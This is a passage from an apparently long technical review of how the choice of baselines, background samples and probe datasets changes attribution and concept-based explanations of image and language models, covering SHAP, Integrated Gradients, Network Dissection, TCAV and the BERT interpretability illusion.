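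But the categories only supply an alternative output, and many images can produce the same output. With the additive bird score, 3 × wing + 2 × sky, a reference with a wing value of 0.3 and a sky value of 0.9 scores 2.7, and so does one with a wing value of 0.9 and a sky value of 0. The original photograph scores 4.2. Relative to the first reference, the wing's attribution is 1.5 and the sky's is 0. Relative to the second, the wing's is −0.3 and the sky's is 1.8.

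A rule about the baseline's output can't settle which features get the credit. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes the baseline as a neutral input on the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided between classes. But with thousands of pixels, an enormous number of images lie on that boundary. Black, grey and blurred images only imperfectly meet the other condition, that the baseline should contain no information.

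*Memory Wrap* (2021), which presents an add-on for image classifiers, used a white baseline for photographs of house numbers because white is a common background in that dataset. When a photograph showed white digits on black, the attribution map highlighted the edges of the digits and left their insides blank.

### References in medical images

Microscope slides of tissue are so large that software usually divides them into patches and gives the classifier a list of numbers for each. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) reports problems with the usual references. A list of zeros may have an unintended meaning to the classifier. The dataset's average leans towards the most common class, as the set of all loan customers did. Random patches may come from the same class as the slide, which makes it harder to see what sets that class apart, just as winter landscapes hid an image classifier's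 use of snow.

The researchers therefore compare tumour slides with patches from tumour-free slides, and they report clearer maps, as we would expect from the formula. This comparison suits a pathologist who wants to know why the classifier scored a slide higher than healthy ones, but not one who wants to know why it scored one tumour higher than another.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compares baselines on chest X-rays, brain scans and manometry, which records pressure inside the body. Each dataset includes outlines of the diseased areas. The paper proposes counterfactual baselines, altered images intended to show the patient without the disease. It reports that these consistently highlighted the relevant pixels better than standard baselines did. This suggests that the choice of baseline also matters in real medical images. But a classifier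 may rely on something outside the outlined area, and a map that highlights it would then describe the classifier correctly.

Brain-scan studies also use different references for Integrated Gradients. *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* uses an average scan of cognitively normal people. *An interpretable generative multimodal neuroimaging-genomics framework for decoding Alzheimer's disease* uses a volume of zeros for the structural scan. *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies*, on Parkinson's disease, also uses a black volume.

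The difference could matter a great deal for dementia. As the brain shrinks, the space fills with fluid, which looks dark on the most common type of structural scan. If the software leaves dark areas close to zero, a black baseline will give them little attribution, even if the classifier relies on them. If the baseline is an average healthy brain, which has tissue in many of these places, the same areas can receive a large attribution. A reader who compared the two maps without checking the baselines might conclude that the classifiers had learned different signs of disease. The Parkinson's researchers also squared their attributions before averaging them, so their maps don't show whether a region raised or lowered the score.

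### How much can a fresh sample change?

Suppose someone draws references at random from a large collection in which half the photographs show sky and half show forest. In the additive example, sky's attribution is 0 or 1.6 against a single photograph and 0.8 on average. Both values are 0.8 away from the average, so the standard deviation is also 0.8. With $n$ references, the standard error, or typical error of the estimated attribution, is

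$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is 0.25 for 10 references and 0.08 for 100.

Switching from a collection in which half the photographs show sky to one in which only a quarter do raises sky's attribution from 0.8 to 1.2. Using more references does not remove this change of 0.4, but a small sample can hide it. If two analysts each draw ten references from the half-sky collection, the difference between their results has a standard deviation of about 0.36. A difference of 0.4 is therefore weak evidence that two analysts used different collections. With 100 references each, the standard deviation falls to 0.11, and a difference of 0.4 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

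Small errors can change a ranking when two features are nearly tied. If every reference had a wing value of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the wing's attribution would be 0.9, just ahead of sky's 0.8. Sky would then rank first in any sample of ten references that contained six or more forest photographs, which happens 38 per cent of the time. With 100 references, sky would still rank first about 10 per cent of the time.

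*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measures this effect in trained models, again using tabular data about people. The researchers kept the model and the case fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new background set of 100 rows, a size common in SHAP's tutorials. They compared the five explanations in pairs. The figures below are for random background rows and a neural network called FT-Transformer.

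| Dataset | Cases explained | Pairs of runs with different top features | Cases where the five runs did not all agree on the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

Woźnica and colleagues' loan applicant also comes from the Give Me Some Credit dataset. For about two thirds of the dataset's cases, the feature identified as the main reason for a prediction varied between runs.

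The attributions themselves usually changed very little. The researchers suggest that rankings changed because many features had similar attributions, as in the near tie between wing and sky. Explanations could be unstable even when the network was confident. It rated one customer in the German data a bad risk with a probability of 0.94, yet two runs gave top-three lists with no feature in common. Loan size ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and number of existing loans from second to eleventh. This customer was an extreme case. The typical customer in that dataset had three features that reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

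The background rows account for only part of this noise. SHAP software also samples combinations of features when there are too many to try. The diabetes data has 8 features and only 256 combinations, so the software could try them all. When the researchers used the entire training set as the background, the disagreement rounded to zero. The German data has 16 features and 65,536 combinations, of which the software tried at most 1,024. Even with the entire training set as the background, which leaves no choice of rows, the top three features still differed in about 9 to 13 per cent of comparisons for the two types of neural network.

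For the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the software could try all 1,024 combinations of the 10 features, so the disagreement more likely comes from the background rows. The researchers do not claim to have isolated their effect. The top three features differed in 49 per cent of comparisons with 100 background rows, but in only 19 per cent with 1,600.

The researchers also tried k-means, which groups the training rows into clusters and uses one representative point for each. Repeated runs then agreed much more closely. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those for the full training set in 89 per cent of comparisons, compared with 6 per cent for random rows. The representative points form a different population, so SHAP values computed with them can be stable but far from those computed with the training data. An analyst who checks only whether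 repeated runs agree would miss this difference.

Photographs usually have more regions than these tables have columns. In a further test on heart data with 278 features, the top three differed in 78 to 84 per cent of comparisons. This only hints that photographs may have similar problems, because the researchers limited each explanation to ten features and did not test whether the number of features caused the disagreement.

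### The case for treating each reference as a question

A larger sample would remove the noise but would not make Lodygin's three explanations agree. In *The Explanation Game* (2019), Merrick and Taly argue that such explanations need not agree. Drawing on cognitive psychology, they treat explanations as contrastive, meaning that people explain why something happened by comparing it with an alternative. Attributions fit this description because they show what moves a prediction away from the predictions for the references. They therefore want the person asking for an explanation to choose the references deliberately, as part of the question.

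The analyst starts with a question, such as why this slide scored higher for tumour than healthy slides do, and chooses a population of reference images that fits it. The analyst then draws a sample from that population and calculates Shapley values against each reference. The average of these values gives the usual SHAP values, and their spread gives the uncertainty of that average.

The separate values can show variation that the average hides. Against the half-sky collection, sky's attribution is either 0 or 1.6, never the average of 0.8. An analyst who sees this might ask separately why the photograph scored higher than the sky photographs and why it scored higher than the forest photographs.

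This defence works well for the goalkeeper, Lodygin, because the groups are known, each comparison makes sense, and he can decide which one helps him. It also works for the climate maps, because a scientist may reasonably want to know both which regions made 2022 warmer than the late nineteenth century and which made it cooler than the end of this century. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore see the choice of baseline as an opportunity.

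### Where the defence fails

People can't interpret an attribution properly if they don't know which reference it used. Mamalakis and colleagues report that geoscience papers typically don't discuss the baseline when they use attribution methods. Some methods also use a fixed reference that the user doesn't choose. Input×Gradient, for example, multiplies each input value by the derivative of the model's output with respect to that value, which amounts to using a reference of zeros. Someone who compares its map with a SHAP map based on real photographs may blame the methods for a difference caused by their references.

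A reader also needs to know how the software prepared the data, as with the photographs in which zero meant brownish grey. Higgs and colleagues note that, in the original units, a baseline of zeros represents a state that the Lorenz-63 system never visits. After software subtracts each variable's average, the same baseline represents the average state.

Even a fully disclosed comparison doesn't support every claim about the classifier. If an auditor wants to know whether a classifier relies on snow in general, an attribution of zero against one reference population can't rule it out, as the sky photographs showed. An accurate nonzero attribution is more informative. It shows that the feature affects the score for at least some inputs, because a feature that never affects the score gets zero.

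Advice about what to change also requires more than a comparison with a reference sample. Woźnica and colleagues use their examples to suggest what the goalkeeper and the loan applicant should improve. In an additive model, moving one feature to its reference value changes the score by the size of its attribution, but when features interact, the two amounts can differ. With the score wing × sky and the forest reference, the wing's attribution was 0.40, yet moving only the wing to its reference value of 0 lowers the score from 0.72 to 0. Even if the model's prediction changes as expected, the goalkeeper's actual market value may not change in the same way.

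Some comparisons use a reference so unrealistic that the resulting attributions have little value. The climate network was never trained on a map that was zero everywhere. Its output for that map was still almost 0°C, and the attributions made physical sense, but another network could have given an erratic output. Higgs and colleagues argue that attributions based on implausible inputs reveal more about a model's limitations than about the system it represents. They point out that even the average state may never occur, especially in systems with many variables.

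The contrastive argument also can't justify differences between random samples from the same population. Suppose one run ranks the size of a loan as the main reason for a refusal and another ranks the applicant's savings first. Both runs estimate the same attributions, so at least one has the wrong feature in first place, unless the two are exactly tied. Analysts can measure this estimation error by repeating the calculation, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* recommends reporting the spread across several runs instead of a single result.

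### Who chooses the question?

Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to choose the references. Bordt and colleagues point out that the organisation that built the system usually provides the explanation, and that its interests may differ from the recipient's. They call a setting cooperative when everyone wants the most useful explanation, as when developers debug their own model or a company builds a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. People in these settings can try several references and discuss the results.

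A refused loan is different because the applicant may want grounds to challenge the decision, while the bank wants it to stand. Bordt and colleagues call this setting adversarial and argue that it has no neutral choice of explanation. A complicated model allows many explanations of the same decision, and nothing in the model identifies one as the true one. The bank usually chooses which to give. An interested party can choose a reference set that favors its side and still calculate every attribution correctly.

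Woźnica and colleagues recommend different reference samples for different questions about a loan. They suggest comparing an applicant who defaulted with other defaulters when the bank is examining his case, and comparing a customer who wants to know how to get a loan with people who repaid. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the most important variables can differ between them. If the bank and the applicant disagree about which comparison matters, they can't use SHAP to decide.

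An auditor could specify the reference dataset in advance so that the bank can't pick one after seeing the results. Woźnica and colleagues recommend this and suggest using the training data because it is directly linked to the model. But the training data isn't neutral, because most customers in the credit dataset repaid and the comparison would mostly be with them. The bank may also have collected the training data itself.

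Bordt and colleagues limit their argument to explanations of individual decisions about people, based on tabular data. It would apply less to a hospital testing its own X-ray classifier than to an insurer rejecting a claim on the basis of photographs. They conclude that where society is unwilling to leave the provider any discretion, it should forbid black-box models and favour ones that people can interpret directly. In the two-variable credit score, for example, the SHAP values still depend on the reference, but an applicant who can see the weights of 5/3 and 2/3 can work out any comparison without the bank's help.

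## How does the choice of labelled images change the concepts an explanation names?

In the examples so far, the features already had names, such as reflexes, income or sky, and the choice of reference images changed only the numbers. Concept-based methods also take the names from the reference images, using the labels in a probe dataset to describe what a neuron responds to or which concepts matter for a class. Two analysts with different probe datasets may therefore describe the same classifier in different words.

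### How Network Dissection chooses a label

Network Dissection compares the areas where a neuron is most active with the areas that people have labelled. The score of neuron $k$ for concept $c$ is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

$M_k(x)$ is the marked area in image $x$, where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5 per cent for the whole dataset, and $L_c(x)$ is the area labelled $c$. Some images in Broden have labels for, say, objects but not textures, so the sums include only images with at least one label of the same category as $c$. The neuron gets the label of the highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

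The score depends on how common each concept is. Suppose rugs cover 20,000 positions in a probe dataset and dogs cover 500. A neuron that responds to shaggy textures marks 5,000 positions, including 22 per cent of the rug area (4,400) and 22 per cent of the dog area (110). Its score for "rug" is 4,400 / (5,000 + 20,000 − 4,400) = 0.21, and its score for "dog" is 110 / (5,000 + 500 − 110) = 0.02. The neuron is labelled "rug", and "dog" falls below the threshold. In a second dataset with the two areas swapped, the label would be "dog" and "rug" would fall below the threshold, although the neuron responds to the same share of each.

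Some concepts can't pass because they cover too much or too little of the dataset. If every image has labels of the right category, the marked area is about 0.5 per cent of the dataset. A concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent can't reach 0.04 even if every marked position lies inside it, because 0.5 / 12.5 = 0.04. In a collection of landscapes where the sky fills a third of the pixels, no neuron could get the label "sky". A concept that covers less than 0.02 per cent can't pass either.

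The vocabulary of labels also affects which concept an explanation names. Bau and colleagues report that Network Dissection labelled one neuron in a scene classifier "crosswalk", while a person had described it as "horizontal lines". Both descriptions fit the same images, but only the second would lead a reader to expect the neuron to respond to a venetian blind.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a 2023 critique, calls the threshold of 0.04 surprisingly low and notes that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. If the marked and labelled areas are the same size, they need to share only about 8 per cent of their area to reach it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up by the Network Dissection researchers, had already reported that other thresholds change how many neurons count as detectors but not how networks rank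 against each other. This supports comparisons between networks but doesn't make the name of any particular neuron more reliable. The critique also notes that overlap doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron for anything related to the concept.

### How TCAV uses three sets of images

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures a concept's effect on the class score. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with stripes and zebras in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

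The analyst collects images that show the concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random counterexamples. The software runs both sets through the network, records their activations in a chosen layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates them. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the concept images. The analyst then takes images of the class, here zebras, and computes for each one how the class score would change if its activations moved slightly in the direction of $v$:

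$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations that image $x$ produces in the layer, and $h$ computes the class score from them. The TCAV score is the share of class images for which $S(x)$ is positive, regardless of how large it is. A score of 0.9 means that moving the activations towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for nine zebra images out of ten.

Changing any of the three sets can change the result. A vector reflects whatever the concept images have in common, including features the analyst didn't intend. Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, probably because of the executives' suits.

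The choice of counterexamples affects what the vector captures because the vector, like an attribution, describes a difference between two sets. A vector that separates stripes from random photographs may partly capture texture in general. Kim and colleagues also describe a variant that replaces the random photographs with images of related concepts, such as dots and meshes, so that the vector captures what distinguishes stripes from other textures.

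The TCAV score then depends on which class images it averages over. Suppose moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 90 per cent of close-ups but in only 40 per cent of photographs of distant herds. An equal mix gives a TCAV score of 0.65, and close-ups alone give 0.9.

Any two sets of images yield a vector, even if the concept images have nothing in common. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new counterexamples, typically 500 times, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. The concept images stay the same, so the test can't measure how the result would change if they came from another source.

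### One scene classifier, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how using a different source of labelled images affects an explanation. They used a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network that other researchers had trained on the Places365 dataset to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained it once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both are subsets of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

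Their simplest method fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's answer from the concepts people have labelled in each image, with a penalty for using many concepts. It doesn't use the network's internal workings. The explanation of a class consists of the concepts with the largest weights. Five of the ten randomly chosen classes appear below.

| Scene class | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
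|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

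The two lists share no concepts for the hockey arena or the legislative chamber, and exactly one for each of the other eight classes. The shared concept is often the obvious one, such as the bed in a bedroom. Someone who read only the Pascal list for corn fields might suspect that the classifier had learned a spurious link with dogs, but the ADE20k list gives no reason to suspect this.

Network Dissection gave 123 neurons in the second-to-last layer a label with each dataset. About half of these neurons got very different labels from the two datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues report 60 in their main text and 69 in the appendix of the paper's longer version.

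| Neuron | ADE20k label | Score | Pascal label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

Whether two labels are "very different" is a matter of judgement. The 69 include two neurons labelled "car" with ADE20k and "bus" with Pascal, and one labelled "sea" with one dataset and "boat" with the other. But the count leaves out neurons that got a label from only one dataset, which is also a disagreement.

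Most of the conflicting labels are weak, and none of the 69 neurons scored above 0.1 with both datasets. If the threshold were 0.1 instead of 0.04, only three of the 123 neurons would keep both labels, and the labels agree for all three (car, sofa and water). But a stricter threshold would hide the dependence on the dataset more than remove it. For example, neuron 257 would still be labelled a bus detector with Pascal but would have no label with ADE20k.

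For TCAV, the researchers computed vectors for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both ADE20k and Pascal. They compared each concept's two vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The values ranged from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling". The 32 published values have a mean of 0.087, which matches the mean given in a table, and a median of 0.078. The average of 0.078 given in the main text is therefore probably the median.

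These similarities are very low. The layer has 512 neurons, and two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Yet the vectors could still detect their concepts in held-out images from their own dataset. The AUC, which is the chance that a vector ranks a random photograph with the concept above a random one without it, averaged 92 per cent for the ADE20k vectors and 88 per cent for the Pascal vectors.

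### What differs between the two datasets?

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the composition of the datasets. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal's images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's, which may be why "dog" turned up in the Pascal explanation of corn fields. Their other example is chairs, which appear in 13.5 per cent of Pascal's images and 16.7 per cent of ADE20k's, a gap too small to explain much by itself.

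The photographs also differ in what they show. Pascal's bedrooms tend to be close views of a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Pascal's tree farms include people, unlike ADE20k's. A vector for "bed" fitted to Pascal could therefore partly represent sleeping people or animals, and it would still separate Pascal's beds from its other images very well.

The annotators' vocabularies differ too (for example, "autobus" and "bus"). The experiment changed the frequency of concepts, the style of the photographs and the vocabulary all at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Removing dogs from Pascal until they appeared in 0.5 per cent of images would test the effect of frequency alone.

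To measure how close each dataset is to the classifier's training images, the researchers refitted the network's final layer to reproduce the original predictions on that dataset. The refitted network matched 75.7 per cent of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7 per cent on Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the classifier's behaviour an explanation from each dataset could capture, and they recommend probe datasets that resemble the training data. However, the gap between the figures may exaggerate the difference in similarity, because a network fitted to fewer examples would do worse even if the images were equally similar. The researchers used 60 per cent of each dataset for fitting, which gave about 17 images for each of the 365 classes with Pascal and about 32 with ADE20k.

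### Could both labels be right?

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. If neuron 239 responds to pool tables and to horses, both labels are correct, and each dataset revealed only one of the two concepts.

Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the 69 neurons were polysemantic by scoring each one on both concepts within the same dataset. A polysemantic neuron should score above 0.04 for both, but only 7 did, including one that responded to beds and curtains in ADE20k. Neuron 239, by contrast, scored 0.069 for pool tables in ADE20k but only 0.011 for horses, and in Pascal it scored 0.171 for horses and zero for pool tables. The researchers conclude that polysemantic neurons don't explain the result.

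The check is weaker than it looks because a low score may mean either that a neuron does not respond to horses or that the dataset has few of them. The shaggy-texture neuron responded equally to rugs and dogs, yet it would fail the check in both datasets because one of its concepts is rare in each.

Some of the scores also seem to be zero because Pascal and ADE20k use different words for the same objects. For 18 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal label was "bus", "airplane" or "train", and all 18 scored zero for that concept in ADE20k. ADE20k labels these vehicles "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train", and several other neurons got those labels. The zeros apparently came from searching ADE20k for Pascal's words, which matched no labelled areas.

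Many of the 69 neurons could therefore still be polysemantic. If so, the individual labels would be less wrong, but they still wouldn't describe the classifier well. An analyst who has only ADE20k would report that neuron 239 detects pool tables and wouldn't expect its response to a horse.

### Do different vectors give different TCAV scores?

Two vectors can be perpendicular and still lead to the same conclusion. In a layer with two neurons, for example, images with the concept might have activations near (1, 1) and images without it near (0, 0). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would then both separate the two groups perfectly, although their cosine similarity is 0.

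If the class score is 3a + b, where a and b are the first and second activations, moving one unit along (1, 0) raises it by 3 and moving one unit along (0, 1) raises it by 1. The TCAV score is 1 for both vectors. If the class score is instead 3a − b, moving along (0, 1) lowers it, so the TCAV score is still 1 for (1, 0) but 0 for (0, 1). The cosine between the vectors is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

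Ramaswamy and colleagues compared vectors but not the TCAV scores that follow from them. They took the vectors from the layer just before the output of a ResNet18, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of that layer's activations. The derivative of a class score is therefore the same for every image. Moving along a given vector raises the score for all the class images or for none of them, so every TCAV score is 1 or 0. The scores from an ADE20k vector and a Pascal vector must then either agree completely or disagree completely, and the published cosines leave open whether they often disagree.

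Part of the low similarity may also be estimation error. A concept that appears in 1 per cent of ADE20k is present in only about 120 of the images used for fitting, which is few for a vector with 512 components. Two vectors fitted to separate halves of ADE20k might not be very similar either. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the low similarity comes from the change of dataset. The differences in the concept lists and in the neuron labels are the stronger evidence in the paper.

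### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

The concepts in an explanation can be harder to learn from a network's features than the class they explain, although people who explain "bathroom" with "toilet" and "shower" usually assume that the network recognises these objects and infers the bathroom from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well simple classifiers could learn each concept and scene class from a trained network's features, using average precision adjusted to make rare and common categories comparable. The median was 7.6 per cent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. "Bathroom" reached 43.3 per cent, more than any of the five main concepts in its explanation, which ranged from 39.9 per cent for "toilet" to 9.6 per cent for "screen door".

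The researchers argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. This is slightly too strong, since several unreliable cues can together identify a bathroom better than any one of them. But the argument casts doubt on explanations in which all the concepts are much harder to learn than the class. A larger vocabulary of concepts can also make explanations harder to use. In a study with 125 participants, people recognised 72 per cent of the concepts in a photograph when they had a list of 8, and 57 per cent with a list of 32.

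Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each method on a single classifier because few datasets have concept labels. The hockey arena, the 123 neurons and the 32 vectors all come from the same ResNet18. The proportion of conflicting labels could be quite different in another network.

### How stable are the results within one dataset?

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined the noise caused by drawing different samples from one collection. It supports the general point that these explanations depend on the images used, but doesn't repeat the comparison of ADE20k with Pascal.

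Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the concept images fixed and redrew the random counterexamples. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of counterexamples. Their experiments with $N$ between 10 and 300 showed the same pattern for several image classifiers and for models of text and tabular data. Drawing more counterexamples from Pascal would not remove the difference between the ADE20k and Pascal vectors, because the added images would still come from Pascal.

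In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV scores stopped falling as $N$ grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to class images whose sensitivity $S(x)$ is close to zero. TCAV counts only the sign of $S(x)$, so a tiny change in the vector can flip it from positive to negative for these images. Averaging the scores from several independent runs reduces the variance. Wenkmann and Garreau cite the low cosines in the 2023 conference version of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper as a known problem, separate from the one they study.

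For neuron labels, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on the error in a concept's score. For a score based on the AUC, the limit is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $\rho$ is the share that show the concept, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the error is larger. With a risk of 5 per cent and the figures for dogs, the limit is 0.14 for ADE20k and 0.04 for Pascal. ADE20k gives the less reliable score although it has twice as many images, because so few of them contain a dog. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller.

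Yan and colleagues also relabelled neurons in an ImageNet classifier 100 times, each time using a new sample drawn with replacement from the probe dataset, so that some images appeared more than once and others not at all. For each neuron, they reported the set of labels that together accounted for at least 95 of the 100 runs, instead of a single label. Network Dissection gave steadier labels than the newer CLIP-Dissect, possibly because Network Dissection uses the position of the concept in the image.

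A label that is stable in this test might still change with another dataset. Every sample has roughly the same composition as the dataset it came from, so a neuron could be labelled a "pool table" detector in all 100 ADE20k samples and a "horse" detector in all 100 Pascal samples. The mathematical guarantee has the same limitation, because it assumes that the right concept is on the list, and which concept is right depends on the population the probe images come from.

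### Labels without human annotators

CLIP-Dissect needs no concept labels. According to *From Colors to Classes* (2025), the analyst supplies a set of images and a list of words. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, scores how well each word fits each image. CLIP-Dissect then gives each neuron the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations on the images that activate it most.

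CLIP-Dissect doesn't limit the analyst to the annotators' vocabulary, but its results still depend on the choice of images. If none of the images shows a horse, the method is unlikely to choose the word "horse", even if the neuron would respond strongly to one. Its labels can also be vague, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic" in the tests by Yan and colleagues.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, keep the overlap score of Network Dissection but replace the human annotators with a model that outlines any object the user names. Their method can also combine concepts, as in "(cat and white) or dog", which suits polysemantic neurons. They tested it on a ResNet18 trained on Places365, with ADE20k as the probe dataset. For the strongest activations, the average overlap was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with the human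 ones. Despite these similar scores, La Rosa and Gilpin report that the explanations can differ in how specific their concepts are.

Because the images stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of the annotations. An analyst could also use the method to test the effect of the images, by giving the model one list of words, having it outline those objects in both ADE20k and Pascal, and using each dataset to label the same neurons. "Autobus" and "bus" would no longer count as different concepts, and any remaining disagreement would come from the photographs or from the model's mistakes in outlining them.

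## What do example images and averages leave out?

An analyst can avoid disagreements over labels, such as "autobus" versus "bus", by looking at the images that activate a neuron instead of naming what they show. But the analyst sees only images from the reference dataset, and usually only the few top-ranked ones.

### How software ranks the images

A convolutional unit produces an activation map for each image, so the software has to reduce each map to one number before ranking the images. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes two common choices: the sum of the activations at all positions and the highest activation.

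Ranking images by the sum of a unit's activations can select different examples than ranking them by the maximum. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 at nine positions in a photograph of a brick wall and an activation of 10 at one position in a photograph of a street, with zero elsewhere in both. The wall ranks first by the sum (18 against 10), and the street ranks first by the maximum (10 against 2). Images with a high sum tend to show the pattern the unit responds to in many places, while images with a high maximum may show it in only one small area, which makes them harder to interpret.

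### What the top images can hide

A ranking can only include images from the collection. *DUNE* (2026) presents a method for separating the different concepts a unit responds to, and notes that the choice of dataset determines which concepts the method can extract.

Even if the collection contains the right images, they may not reach the top nine. Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit that responds to both human and lion faces. Suppose human faces typically activate it at 10 and lion faces at 9. In a collection with thousands of portraits, the top nine images will probably all show people, and the analyst will report a human face detector. In a collection of wildlife photographs, the same unit will look like a lion detector. A longer list can help, as *DUNE* illustrates with a unit whose most activating image regions include dogs, violins and oceans.

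It may also be unclear which part of an image matters, as with the bird on a branch. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives the example of a neuron that might recognise planes or only planes in the sky. More photographs of flying planes won't show which, so the analyst needs photographs of planes on the ground, and the collection may not have any.

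Achtibat and colleagues crop each image to the area that can affect the unit's most active position. They then map what activates the unit within the crop and black out everything below 40 per cent of the map's maximum. In one of their examples, a bird has a striking red dot on its head, but the unit responds to the stripes on its breast. The researchers admit that the uncropped photographs had misled them too. Cropping shows where the unit responds, but the analyst still has to work out whether the colour, shape or texture there causes the response.

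### One neuron, three interpretations

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether top-activating examples from different datasets lead to the same interpretation. BERT is a language model, so their examples were sentences instead of images. Its last layer represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each position in the list as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model, drawn from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels.

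For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. An analyst with only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

To see how common this was, two researchers judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-activating sets for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, but this average appears to rest on a small sample, since the published results cover only 25 sets for neurons.

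The researchers also ranked sentences by random weighted combinations of the 768 numbers, and both judges found patterns in 82 per cent of those sets. A clear pattern among a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a special role, because random combinations produce patterns about as often.

A further test did not rely on human judgement. For each neuron and each of 915 common words, the researchers split the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, far more than the 1.7 per cent expected by chance, but only 1.9 per cent showed it in all four datasets. Some neurons seem to track something general, but most trends found in one dataset don't hold across the others.

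Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of BERT's space of sentences. A simple classifier could tell which dataset a sentence came from using the 768 numbers that represent it in BERT. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of related sentences, and each dataset has a different cluster there. The judges may also have seen patterns that weren't there, since some reported patterns far more often than others.

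The most unusual 1 per cent of Quora sentences also filled 48 per cent of all the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Removing the unusual sentences did not eliminate the illusion.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting results to subtle polysemanticity in the neurons. This may be part of the explanation, but the results for random directions suggest that the arrangement of the sentences also matters.

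### Would a more varied collection help?

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that their study of language models may avoid the illusion. They chose neurons that help to predict one particular word because they expected these to behave more consistently than other neurons. They also took their examples from The Pile, which combines many smaller datasets of code, books, academic writing and other text. Each of the 50 sets of top examples they counted came from at least two of these datasets, and 36 came from four or more.

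This is a reasonable reply, since a pattern that appears in both code and novels is less likely to be a quirk of either. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text. They did not test whether their explanations changed from one smaller dataset to another.

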